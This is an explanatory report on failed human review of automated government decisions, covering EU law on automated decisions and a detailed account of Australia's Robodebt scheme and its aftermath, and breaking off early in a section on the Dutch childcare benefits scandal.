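# Automated decisions in benefits, courts, child protection and asylum: case histories of failed human review and how errors were corrected

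## How public bodies automate decisions, and where people can step in

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to answer questions about particular people, or to help officials answer them. These questions include whether a family qualifies for a benefit, whether a claim looks fraudulent, how many hours of home care a disabled person receives, and how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The usual motive is to save money. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study of systems that governments paused or dropped, describes agencies that turned to such software for efficiency while their budgets shrank.

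The term "automated decision" is used for both fully automated decisions and decision support. In a fully automated decision, software makes a decision about a person and puts it into effect without anyone deciding the case. In decision support, software supplies a score, a summary or a recommendation, and an official formally decides. How much judgment the official actually exercises varies between offices, and much of the argument over these systems is about this. In human review, an official checks the software's result and confirms or changes it, before or after it takes effect. An override is a reviewer's decision that differs from the software's result.

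### One claim from start to finish

In an invented case, a part-time school cook earns 900 a month and receives a top-up benefit of 250, which stops in any month when her earnings pass 1,400. In April a new catering firm takes over the school kitchen. The old firm's payroll software keeps reporting her wage for three more months, so the tax office has two monthly wages of 900 on record for her one job.

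The process begins with data matching. The benefits agency's software looks up the cook's identity number in the tax records and finds 1,800 a month where she declared 900. A payroll clerk at the old firm or an analyst at the agency could notice the mistake, but only if they saw both wage records together and recognised that the two company names referred to the same kitchen. The cook cannot notice it because nobody has told her about the match.

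Next the software applies a rule (no benefit above 1,400) or calculates a risk score, which is a number or category that estimates how likely an outcome is, in this case fraud. Programmers, testers and agency lawyers could catch a fault at this stage. They would need the text of the law beside the code, and test cases that include unusual circumstances, such as two employers in one month, back pay or a change of name.

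Under decision support, a caseworker now sees a recommendation on screen that reads "probable overpayment, 750". No one in the agency is better placed to find the error, since one phone call to the school would settle it. But the caseworker needs the time to call, the authority to close the case, and a screen that shows the two employer names behind the total, because they can't check the total without them.

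At the decision stage, the caseworker confirms the debt or, in a fully automated system, the software books it overnight. A supervisor could still become suspicious from the statistics, for instance if caseworkers confirm 999 of every 1,000 recommendations. That rate alone doesn't prove a problem, because the recommendations may be good, but it is a reason to read some of the files.

The notice gives the cook her first chance to challenge the decision. She knows that she has one job and the agency does not, but if the letter gives only the sum, she can't tell what to correct. She needs the months, the income figures and the names of the employers. She may also have to prove that she was not overpaid. Redden and colleagues found that the authorities put this burden on the people they accused in Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment system. The cook would need payslips, and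 perhaps a letter from a firm that has lost the contract and has no reason to answer.

The agency may start recovering the money before anyone has heard her side. It deducts 50 a month from her benefit or hands the debt to a collector. A debt adviser or social worker may then see the hardship without seeing any of the records that caused it. To step in, staff in the recovery unit would need to know that she disputes the debt and have a way to halt the deductions.

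The last step is an appeal. A tribunal member may be the first person who both hears the cook and can demand the wage records from the agency. If the tribunal cancels the debt, she gets her money back. The same payroll fault probably affected everyone else who worked for the old firm, but the ruling helps them only if someone at the agency reads it, traces the error back to the match and reopens their files.

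### Fixed rules and risk scores

A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same facts, and anyone who has the rule and the facts can repeat the calculation. The royal commission on Robodebt called that scheme "a system of business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A wrong result comes from wrong facts, as with the cook, or from a rule that misstates the law. Either fault can be found in a single file.

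The makers of a statistical risk score, by contrast, use records of past cases with known outcomes to estimate how strongly each characteristic is associated with the outcome. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) explains that in classic statistical models, people choose the factors and how they relate to one another, and the algorithm works out only the weights. In more complex models such as neural networks, the algorithm also finds which combinations of factors matter.

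An invented regression formula for benefit fraud might read:

z = −3 + 1.5 (if declared and recorded income differ) + 0.5 (if the employer is new) + 0.8 (if a form came late)

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The cook has an income mismatch and a new employer, so z is −1 and her risk is 27 per cent. Without the stray payroll record, z would be −2.5 and her risk about 8 per cent. If the agency investigates everyone above 20 per cent, it will investigate her only because of the old firm's mistake.

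Even if the data behind the 27 per cent score were correct and the formula worked as intended, only about 27 of every 100 people with the same characteristics would have committed fraud. The other 73 would be innocent but have the same score. A reviewer with one file can check the inputs and look for evidence about that person, but cannot judge whether the formula is accurate, because that requires hundreds or thousands of outcomes, which a caseworker never sees. The past cases used to set the weights also contain only the fraud that investigators found, so if investigators looked harder at one group, the weights will reflect that.

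Most of the systems in the cases that follow use simple rules or regression formulas. Only the newest use language models, for example to summarise a file. Language models are programs that generate text from patterns in very large collections of writing. They have no short rule or short list of weights that a reviewer can inspect, and to check a summary she has to read the documents it was meant to save her from reading.

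### Five ways in which human review fails

The cases come from different countries and legal systems, so this report compares them using its own five labels, listed below. The labels do not come from any statute, court or earlier study.

- Absent review: no person examined the case before the result took effect. The software books the cook's debt overnight and prints the letter.
- Uninformed review: a person examined the case but could not see why the software had produced its result. The caseworker sees "overpayment, 750" and no employer names.
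- Constrained review: a person examined the case, but the agency forbade or discouraged departures from the result, or offered no practical means of making one. The caseworker spots the double wage, and the screen has no button for rejecting a match.
- Ignored correction: a reviewer, tribunal or critic identified the error, and the agency left the system unchanged. The tribunal cancels the cook's debt, and a month later the same match produces a bill for the kitchen porter.
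- Harmful override: a reviewer departed from the software's result and made the decision less accurate or less equal. The caseworker waives correctly calculated debts for claimants who sound respectable on the telephone and enforces them against the rest.

One system can have several of these failures at once, and the remedies differ. Hiring more caseworkers helps when review is absent, but not when a caseworker's screen hides the reasons. Harmful override doesn't fit easily with the other four, which all rest on the sometimes false assumption that a person with good information and the freedom to act would have improved the outcome.

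Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when other available information contradicts it, is a cause of failure rather than a sixth form. A caseworker who can see both wage records and has full authority to reject the match may still confirm it.

### Correction channels

A correction channel is a route for putting an error right. Individual correction repairs one person's case. Systemic correction means stopping or changing the system and reopening the other cases that it affected. Powers vary a good deal between countries, but the usual pattern is this:

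| Channel | What sets it going | For the individual | For everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The person asks the agency to look again | The agency can cancel its decision | Nothing, unless staff report the fault |
| Tribunal | An appeal | Can cancel or replace the decision | Usually nothing direct; others must appeal too |
| Court | A lawsuit, sometimes on behalf of a group | Can grant a remedy to the parties | Can declare a practice unlawful |
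| Ombudsman | A complaint, in some countries also an own inquiry | Can recommend a remedy | Can recommend changes, seldom order them |
| Auditor | The auditor's own programme of work | As a rule nothing | Can expose faults across the whole system |
| Regulator | A complaint or an own inquiry | May order access to data or its correction | May order the agency to stop |
| Press | A tip, a leak or a request for records | Nothing direct | Can make a hidden system known |
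| Parliament | Questions or a committee of inquiry | Nothing direct | Can demand evidence, change the law, vote compensation |

Internal review and tribunals depend on a person who knows that something is wrong and has the stamina to pursue it. Someone who assumes the computer must be right, and pays, never reaches them. Auditors and journalists can act without a complaint from the cook, but they can't refund her 750, so fully correcting an error normally takes more than one channel. According to iTnews, the Robodebt commission recommended adding a permanent one, a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making. It also recommended giving the people affected a plain-language explanation and publishing the rules and algorithms so that outside experts could examine them.

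### European rules on human involvement

Europe's main legal rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

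The obvious way to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR is to have a person make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. It was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

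The CJEU disagreed. The German court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The CJEU held that when a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is already a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, it reasoned, the bank would have to explain a score without knowing how it was produced, while the agency that had this information would not have to disclose it. The Court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. Where national law authorises an automated decision, which is the exception most relevant to a public body, the safeguards must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision.

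SCHUFA is a private company and the case did not involve a benefits office, but by the same reasoning a fraud score would count as a decision wherever caseworkers draw strongly on it. The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly", so it would be open to dispute whether a score counts if a caseworker overrides one in ten. This channel can also take years. The woman complained to the regional data protection commissioner in October 2018, and the Court ruled in December 2023. The ruling answered a question of interpretation for the German court, which still had to decide her case.

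Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR that, in the view of the digital rights network EDRi (2026), would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the member states' early compromise text, which appeared to omit that change. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The amendments are not yet law. Talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

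Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which some critics think asks too much of the people who do the overseeing. The duty does not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the original start date as 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, sets it at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include tools that estimate whether a person will offend again. Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

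Some of the software in the cases below may never fall under Article 14 of the AI Act. To count as an AI system, a program has to do more than basic data processing. Bijlsma and colleagues show that it is unsettled whether classic statistical formulas qualify, and a Dutch inspectorate and the probation service it inspected have argued over one such tool. The rule used to bill the cook is even simpler, and it could fall outside the AI Act altogether yet still produce exactly the kind of decision that Article 22 of the GDPR covers.

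### How cases enter the record

If a caseworker notices the cook's double wage and rings the school, the matter is settled in ten minutes and nobody writes it up. Documenting a case takes someone with the power to compel the release of papers or the persistence to collect them, and this usually happens after serious harm, as with the royal commission on Robodebt and the parliamentary inquiries into the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The documented cases therefore help explain how human review fails, but they are poor evidence of how often it fails. Failures also go unrecorded when the people wronged never complain, so the record could either overstate or understate the failure rate.

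The count by Redden and colleagues gives some idea of the cases beyond the famous scandals. The researchers, most of them at the Data Justice Lab, asked experts for examples and searched public documents between February and September 2020. They found 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Thirty-one of these were already in use, nine were stopped after a pilot, and three were stopped during development. Bans or moratoriums blocked the other 18 in advance.

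Several reasons could apply to one system. Doubts inside government about whether the system worked were a factor in 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, critical media investigations in 24 and legal action in 19. The legal action figure overstates the role of the courts, because it includes nine cases in which city councils passed bans on facial recognition or predictive policing. Without those, the figure is ten. Of the 31 systems stopped after they were in use, 17 had attracted investigative or critical press coverage, and 18 ended as a result of a government review or a legal challenge.

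The researchers say the list may not be exhaustive, and it relies on what experts remembered and reporters had covered. It is also weighted towards policing. Of the 61 systems, 32 are in the justice field, and 17 of those involve facial recognition. Welfare and benefit fraud account for 12, child protection for five and immigration for three. The list does include a few systems that ended with less publicity. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to evaluate a crime prediction program while it was still being tested, and their review informed the decision not to go ahead.

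## Robodebt in Australia: what a royal commission found

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme that the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to find and collect supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Software compared the income recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient did not explain the difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the year and recorded a debt. This was unlawful. Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, lists four official names for successive versions of the programme, including Online Compliance Intervention.

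The Department of Human Services ran the programme and paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law. Much of the later argument is about what officials in one department told officials in the other.

Most of what the public knows about how the programme worked internally comes from a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel testimony and documents. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it from August 2022 to July 2023. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which reprints the commission's overview.

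### How averaging created a debt

A hypothetical warehouse worker earns 2,000 dollars in each of the first 13 fortnights of the Australian financial year, which begins in July. His job ends in late December. For the other 13 fortnights he earns nothing, truthfully declares zero income and receives the full unemployment benefit.

His employer reports 26,000 dollars for the year to the tax office. The software divides this by 26 and gets 1,000 dollars for every fortnight, including the fortnights when he had no work.

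The effect on his benefit depends on the income test. In round figures, a single person on Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment payment, received about 520 dollars a fortnight in the mid-2010s. The first 100 dollars of earnings made no difference. Each dollar between 100 and 250 reduced the payment by 50 cents, and each dollar above 250 reduced it by 60 cents. For earnings of 1,000 dollars:

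reduction = 0.50 × 150 + 0.60 × 750 = 75 + 450 = 525

That is more than the whole payment, so on the averaged figures he had no right to any benefit at all.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | 2,000 | 0 |
| Benefit received | none claimed | 520 |
| Averaged earnings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | 0 |
| Supposed overpayment | 0 | 520 |

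The calculated debt is 13 × 520, or 6,760 dollars, although he owes nothing. The department also added a 10 per cent penalty, which it called a recovery fee, bringing the bill to 7,436 dollars.

If the employer had reported the dates of the job, the software would have spread the 26,000 dollars over the 13 fortnights he worked, when he claimed no benefit, and found no overpayment. But employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year.

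*Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, describes the case of a former student who had worked full-time for six months and then stopped to study on a student benefit. The department averaged the wages over the whole year. The article also cites official statistics showing that about 53 per cent of casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the department's data for the royal commission, had warned about averaging in 2017. He told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

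The Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people would get support when they had little or no money. Averaging defeated that purpose by treating some of the income a person earned in good months as if they had earned it in bad ones.

### What officers used to check

Human Services had compared tax records with declared income for years before 2015, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to open a file. Each year compliance officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 cases with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer could require the employer to supply detailed pay records, and only then might the department raise a debt. Officers sometimes averaged a recipient's income, but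 only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched what they had earned.

Under Robodebt, the tax figure became sufficient evidence of a debt unless the recipient disproved it. Recipients had to make the inquiries that officers had previously made with the backing of legal powers. They had to document earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some former employers had closed, and others were unhelpful. The letters' designers left out the compliance division's telephone number so that recipients would have to respond online, and managers told compliance officers to send callers back to the website.

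Some of those who did respond made their situation worse. The letter listed the employer, the amount and the period for the recipient to confirm. The warehouse worker would probably have confirmed them, since he had earned 26,000 dollars from that firm that year. The system would then have averaged the figure and billed him, without warning him that confirming it would lead to a bill.

Many others never replied. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department, which was using addresses that could be years out of date. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. According to the overview that Tasmanian Times reprinted, the system also made ordinary data errors, such as counting the same wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's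 name.

Review was absent for anyone who did not answer the letter. Putting an employee back into the process would not have been enough to fix it. When the department's staff handled the cases in a manual version in 2015, they also relied on the tax figure if the recipient did not respond. An officer following that rule could not have helped the warehouse worker either. The older checks protected people because officers had to gather evidence before they raised a debt.

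The royal commission's documents show who received which warning and when, but not how well officers would have done if the department had kept them and their old instructions. Nobody ran the old checks and the new system on the same files and compared the errors. The government intended 866,857 reviews for the three financial years from 2010 to 2013 alone, which would have taken more than 40 years at the old rate of 20,000 a year. Officers had already examined the most suspicious files from those years, so the remaining ones probably involved much less money.

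### How many people and how much money

In the most recent official count, Justice Beach of the Federal Court (2026) found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least 1.763 billion dollars against about 433,000 people. It had recovered about 751 million dollars from about 381,000 of them.

The royal commission gave slightly lower amounts in 2023, with 746 million dollars refunded to about 381,000 people and 1.751 billion dollars in debts written off. The amount written off seems to include the refunds, because it is close to the court's total for all debts asserted. If so, about a billion dollars was never collected.

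Other sources give larger numbers of victims. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000, and the class action covered 648,000 people, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021). The sources probably define victims differently. The class includes people who received a letter but had no averaged debt, because the department then calculated their debts from income details they supplied themselves.

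### The legal warning in 2014

Lawyers identified the flaw before the programme existed. In late 2014, Human Services asked Social Services about its idea of averaging income. In-house lawyers at Social Services replied that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. A policy adviser there added that debts calculated by averaging might be wrong.

This warning reached the ministers in a February 2015 briefing, which said the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March officials had drafted a cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was required. It also said, falsely, that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A cabinet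 committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

The royal commission thought the omission plainly occurred because a law permitting averaging would have had to change retrospectively the basis on which people had received benefits years before, and would have met opposition inside and outside parliament. The programme was the main part of a wider package that was expected to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years.

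### The press, internal review and the tribunal

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By December newspapers and social media were full of reports of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debts from debt collectors. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister that month and explained why averaging gave wrong results. Ministers responded by attacking the critics and insisting that the department had not changed how it assessed income.

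The first step for someone with a wrong debt was internal review, where payslips might settle the matter. But an objection to averaging itself seems unlikely to have succeeded there. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews for Human Services, admitted to the royal commission that she had never read a key 2017 tribunal ruling against robodebts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

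The next step was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal decisions independently of the departments that made them. First-tier hearings were private, the department did not normally attend, and the tribunal did not publish those decisions. Applicants had to challenge a calculation that the debt notice did not explain.

Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, decided one such case in March 2017. He required the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, left two questions unanswered and sent written submissions that did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt, and he set the department's decision aside.

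Carney's decision was one of many. Between 2016 and 2022, the tribunal's first tier made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging and around 114 that accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case, according to a speech by the judge who then headed the tribunal (Kyrou, 2024, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*). The department used the disagreement as a reason to keep averaging. The 114 decisions do not necessarily contradict Carney, since averaging can be accurate for someone whose pay was steady. The 431 adverse decisions amount to about one for every thousand people with an averaged debt, so tribunal review reached very few of them.

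Human Services could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where decisions are usually published, but its lawyers concluded that there was no legal error to appeal against. In May 2018, one recommendation against an appeal added that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the royal commission's view that the silence had "shielded" Social Services from bad publicity.

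So the department did what the tribunal ordered in each case, usually by recalculating the debt from other evidence, but kept averaging everyone else's income. The law required the secretary, who headed the department, to take tribunal decisions into account, but Kyrou noted that nobody had told the secretary about the adverse ones. The department also didn't mention them to the tribunal in later cases, although its duties as a government litigant required it to.

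In 2018 another tribunal member found averaging unlawful, relying on an article by Carney, who had left the tribunal by then. Human Services referred this decision to Social Services, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for an opinion. The firm sent a draft in August 2018 agreeing that the averaging was impermissible. Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

### How officials misled the Ombudsman

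The Commonwealth (federal) Ombudsman opened an inquiry on his own initiative in early 2017. Human Services paused the online system that January to fix operational problems, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation report by the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The Ombudsman was in a strong position to stop the programme for good because he could ask for the legal advice, which no welfare recipient had seen.

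By then Social Services had obtained a second opinion from one of its own lawyers, who advised that the department could use averaging "as a last resort" if a person had been given a chance to provide information and hadn't. The lawyer cited no statute or case for this, and the royal commission found that colleagues had pressured the lawyer to reach this conclusion. In reply to the Ombudsman's first request, on 23 February 2017, Social Services sent the new advice and withheld the 2014 advice.

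The Ombudsman asked again, specifically for earlier advice. On 1 March Social Services sent the 2014 opinion but said it no longer applied, because Human Services had since changed its plan so that recipients could correct the tax data, and this removed the need for legislation. The original plan had already included that opportunity. Officials left out the instructions given to the lawyers in 2014, which would have shown that the explanation was false.

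The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised many practical faults but concluded that the system's debts were accurate given the information available, and that its rules reflected the requirements of the law. Human Services employees had contributed a good deal to the report's text. The online system then resumed, and for more than two years ministers cited the report in response to criticism from journalists, academics, welfare groups and a Senate committee.

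The deception only partly explains this failure. From 1 March 2017 the Ombudsman had two contradictory opinions from the same department and an explanation that the royal commission considered both senseless and untrue, but he chose not to raise the question of legality in his report. His office returned to the question in 2018, accepted further reassurances, and let Human Services persuade it not to mention the issue in a 2019 follow-up report.

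### The court cases that ended averaging

Two women took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised Human Services in March that averaging could not establish a debt for someone whose income varied. The department recalculated Masterton's debt to zero from other evidence rather than defend its method before a judge, hoping to end the case without a ruling. At its lawyers' suggestion, it also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser in court matters.

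He answered in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not support a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period reported. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that the averaged data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the responsible minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based only on averaged data.

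Carney had reached essentially the same conclusion 32 months earlier, but the Federal Court's proceedings were public, and the government could not dismiss its orders as the result of one person's case. Even so, the government changed its position because of the Solicitor-General's opinion, which the litigation had prompted.

Lawyers filed a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, on the day of the minister's announcement. In 2020, the government decided to refund the money after the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself. The refunds were the first systemic correction, because people received them without having to appeal.

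The parties settled the remaining claims in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the government agreed to pay 112 million dollars, including legal costs, as interest on the money it had held. Divided evenly among the 381,000 people who had paid, that would have been less than 300 dollars each.

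Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. The New Daily reported that he called the scheme a "shameful chapter" but was not convinced that the government had known from the start that it was unlawful. He remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. He did not have the documents that would have tested this view.

### What the royal commission added

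Most of those documents became public through the royal commission. Holmes could show that the 2014 advice existed, that it was included in the ministers' briefing, and that references to averaging disappeared from the cabinet proposal within two weeks of the minister's signature. She found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She was also scathing about the tribunal, the Ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the office that oversees government legal services, none of which had been a real obstacle to the scheme.

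Some of her recommendations addressed the unpublished tribunal rulings. A new tribunal has since replaced the old one, and the law requires it to publish decisions that involve significant legal conclusions. Its president must inform ministers of systemic faults in its cases. The tribunal can also compel a department to attend a hearing, and a senior panel can issue decisions that most other members must take into account. Kyrou argued that, with these powers, the tribunal would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017 at the latest. He conceded that the department could have avoided a ruling by the senior panel by offering to settle. The department tried this in *Masterton*, so the duty to report systemic faults may be the more useful change.

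### Compensation, ten years on

The commission's documents also led to the reopening of the class action. In September 2024 two former group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They argued that the new evidence supported a claim of misfeasance in public office. An official commits this civil wrong by acting despite knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that the act is unlawful and likely to harm someone.

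In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars in compensation, plus up to 13.5 million for legal costs and 60 million for administration. Attorney-General Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Justice Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. Because the parties settled, no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance. Beach said the elements of the claim are hard to prove, but added that if the unlawfulness was not clear to the government in March 2015, it "certainly became clear by 2017".

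If the warehouse worker had repaid any of his 6,760 dollars, he could now choose a fixed payment of 1,750 dollars without proving any loss. If he had never paid, he could receive 1,000 dollars if he showed that the demand had caused him financial or other compensable harm. Either way, he could instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to 20,000 dollars for distress and similar harm and up to 50,000 dollars for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers, for the first time, people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a robodebt materially contributed to the death.

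People receive nothing if the department calculated their debts from income details they provided, even though they also had to search for old payslips. People who did not register receive nothing either. Registration closed on 6 March 2026, with late registrations allowed until 15 May.

As of 21 October 2026, the law firm administering the settlement expected to make the fixed payments between that month and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. It expected to make the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028. The government has promised to exempt the money from tax and from the income test for benefits, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements and income*. Part of the compensation could otherwise have counted as income.

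### The anti-corruption investigation

The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter of her July 2023 report. The NACC at first declined to investigate. Its independent inspector found that the NACC's commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a retired High Court judge, then reconsidered the referrals. The investigation began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, who heard 39 witnesses in private, including the six.

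In her report of March 2026, Kilgour found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman by leaving out the 2014 advice and then giving the false account of why it no longer applied. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them, while the two departments were preparing the cabinet proposal, that the plan would not involve averaging. Kilgour cleared the other four: Morrison; Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services; Annette Musolino, its chief lawyer; and Catherine Halbert, a senior Social Services official.

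Kilgour referred nobody for prosecution. She wrote that it would have been appropriate to refer both Wilson and Withnell if there had been enough admissible evidence. A criminal court must be satisfied beyond reasonable doubt, and the law bars it from using what the two were compelled to tell her investigation. That testimony included their most damaging admissions. Withnell, for example, told her that he had always known the proposal involved averaging and that he wrote the changes that made it look otherwise. What he had told the royal commission was admissible, but the NACC considered it too weak without the later admissions.

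The two commissions disagree about much of the same conduct. Holmes thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved in 2015 could have believed the plan no longer needed legislation. Kilgour thought it possible that colleagues had persuaded Withnell of this by 26 February 2015, so she did not find that he had meant to mislead cabinet. Holmes found that Halbert had knowingly misled the Ombudsman and that Musolino had dishonestly held back legal advice. She also found that Campbell had been knowingly involved in misleading cabinet and had acted to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman. Kilgour did not find that any of this conduct was corrupt.

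Holmes concluded that Morrison had understood that the plan relied on averaging and had been warned that it was contrary to the law. She raised the question of whether he had known that the cabinet proposal was misleading or had dishonestly avoided asking. Kilgour held that Morrison was entitled to rely on his department, which had failed to tell him that the plan still needed legislation. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this finding and pointed to evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. That evidence describes averaging as a last resort after a compliance officer had made a thorough examination, which is very different from an automatic default. Still, the earlier practice makes it easier to believe that a minister could have mistaken one for the other.

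New documents explain little of the disagreement between Holmes and Kilgour. Those the departments supplied later were largely duplicates of what Holmes already had, and NACC had the rest of her evidence too. But Kilgour heard the witnesses afresh and asked a narrower question, whether each person's conduct was corrupt. She also followed court precedents on how sure an investigator must be before making such a serious finding. A dated email can prove that someone received a warning, but it takes judgment to decide whether that person later believed a colleague who said the problem had gone away, and Holmes and Kilgour judged this differently.

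The outcome angered many of those affected. AAP's *Grossly disappointing* reported one victim's despair. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, welcomed the corruption findings in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), but said the report gave families little comfort and asked for stronger regulation of automated decisions. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) reported that other critics wanted changes to the NACC and better protection for whistleblowers. Kilgour considered public hearings but decided that the case did not meet the legal test for them. She made no recommendations, saying that the government had already carried out the royal commission's reforms to the budget process and to how departments answer the Ombudsman, and that these should be enough to prevent a repetition.

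## Dutch childcare benefits: what parliamentary inquiries and regulators found

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or made them repay whole years of childcare benefit because of small mistakes. The scandal came to wide public attention in 2018 and led the cabinet to resign in January 2021. The government is still paying compensation.

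Software created the debts in Robodebt, but in the Netherlands officials demanded most of the money under a strict reading of the law, and the highest administrative court approved that reading. An algorithm chose some of the claims that officials examined, and the tax office did not tell those officials why the algorithm had chosen them.

### An all-or-nothing benefit

The benefit covers part of what working parents pay for a daycare centre or childminder. About 583,000 households received it in 2020, according to *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). Toeslagen, the benefits department of the tax office, pays in advance based on the details parents enter and reclaims any overpayment long afterwards. Its software calculates each award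 and once a month turns all pending drafts into formal decisions, so for most parents the award is an automated decision.

Parents pay the rest of the childcare bill themselves and must be able to prove it. Toeslagen took the law to mean that a parent who could not prove payment of the full cost had no right to any benefit for that year. The law also required parents to repay any overpayment in full, and Toeslagen concluded that it could not make allowances for hardship or good faith.

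Suppose daycare for a care assistant's child costs 1,000 euros a month, or 12,000 a year. The benefit covers 80 per cent (9,600 euros), and she owes the other 2,400. In December her car breaks down and she misses her last contribution of 200 euros, so 11,800 of the 12,000 euros has been paid.

Strict reading: benefit due = 0, so she repays 9,600.

Proportional reading: benefit due = 0.80 × 11,800 = 9,440, so she repays 160.

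The strict reading makes her debt 60 times as large. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the tax office was just as strict with parents whose childcare contract lacked a signature. It wanted immediate repayment in one sum, and when parents asked what was wrong with their papers, it often would not tell them.

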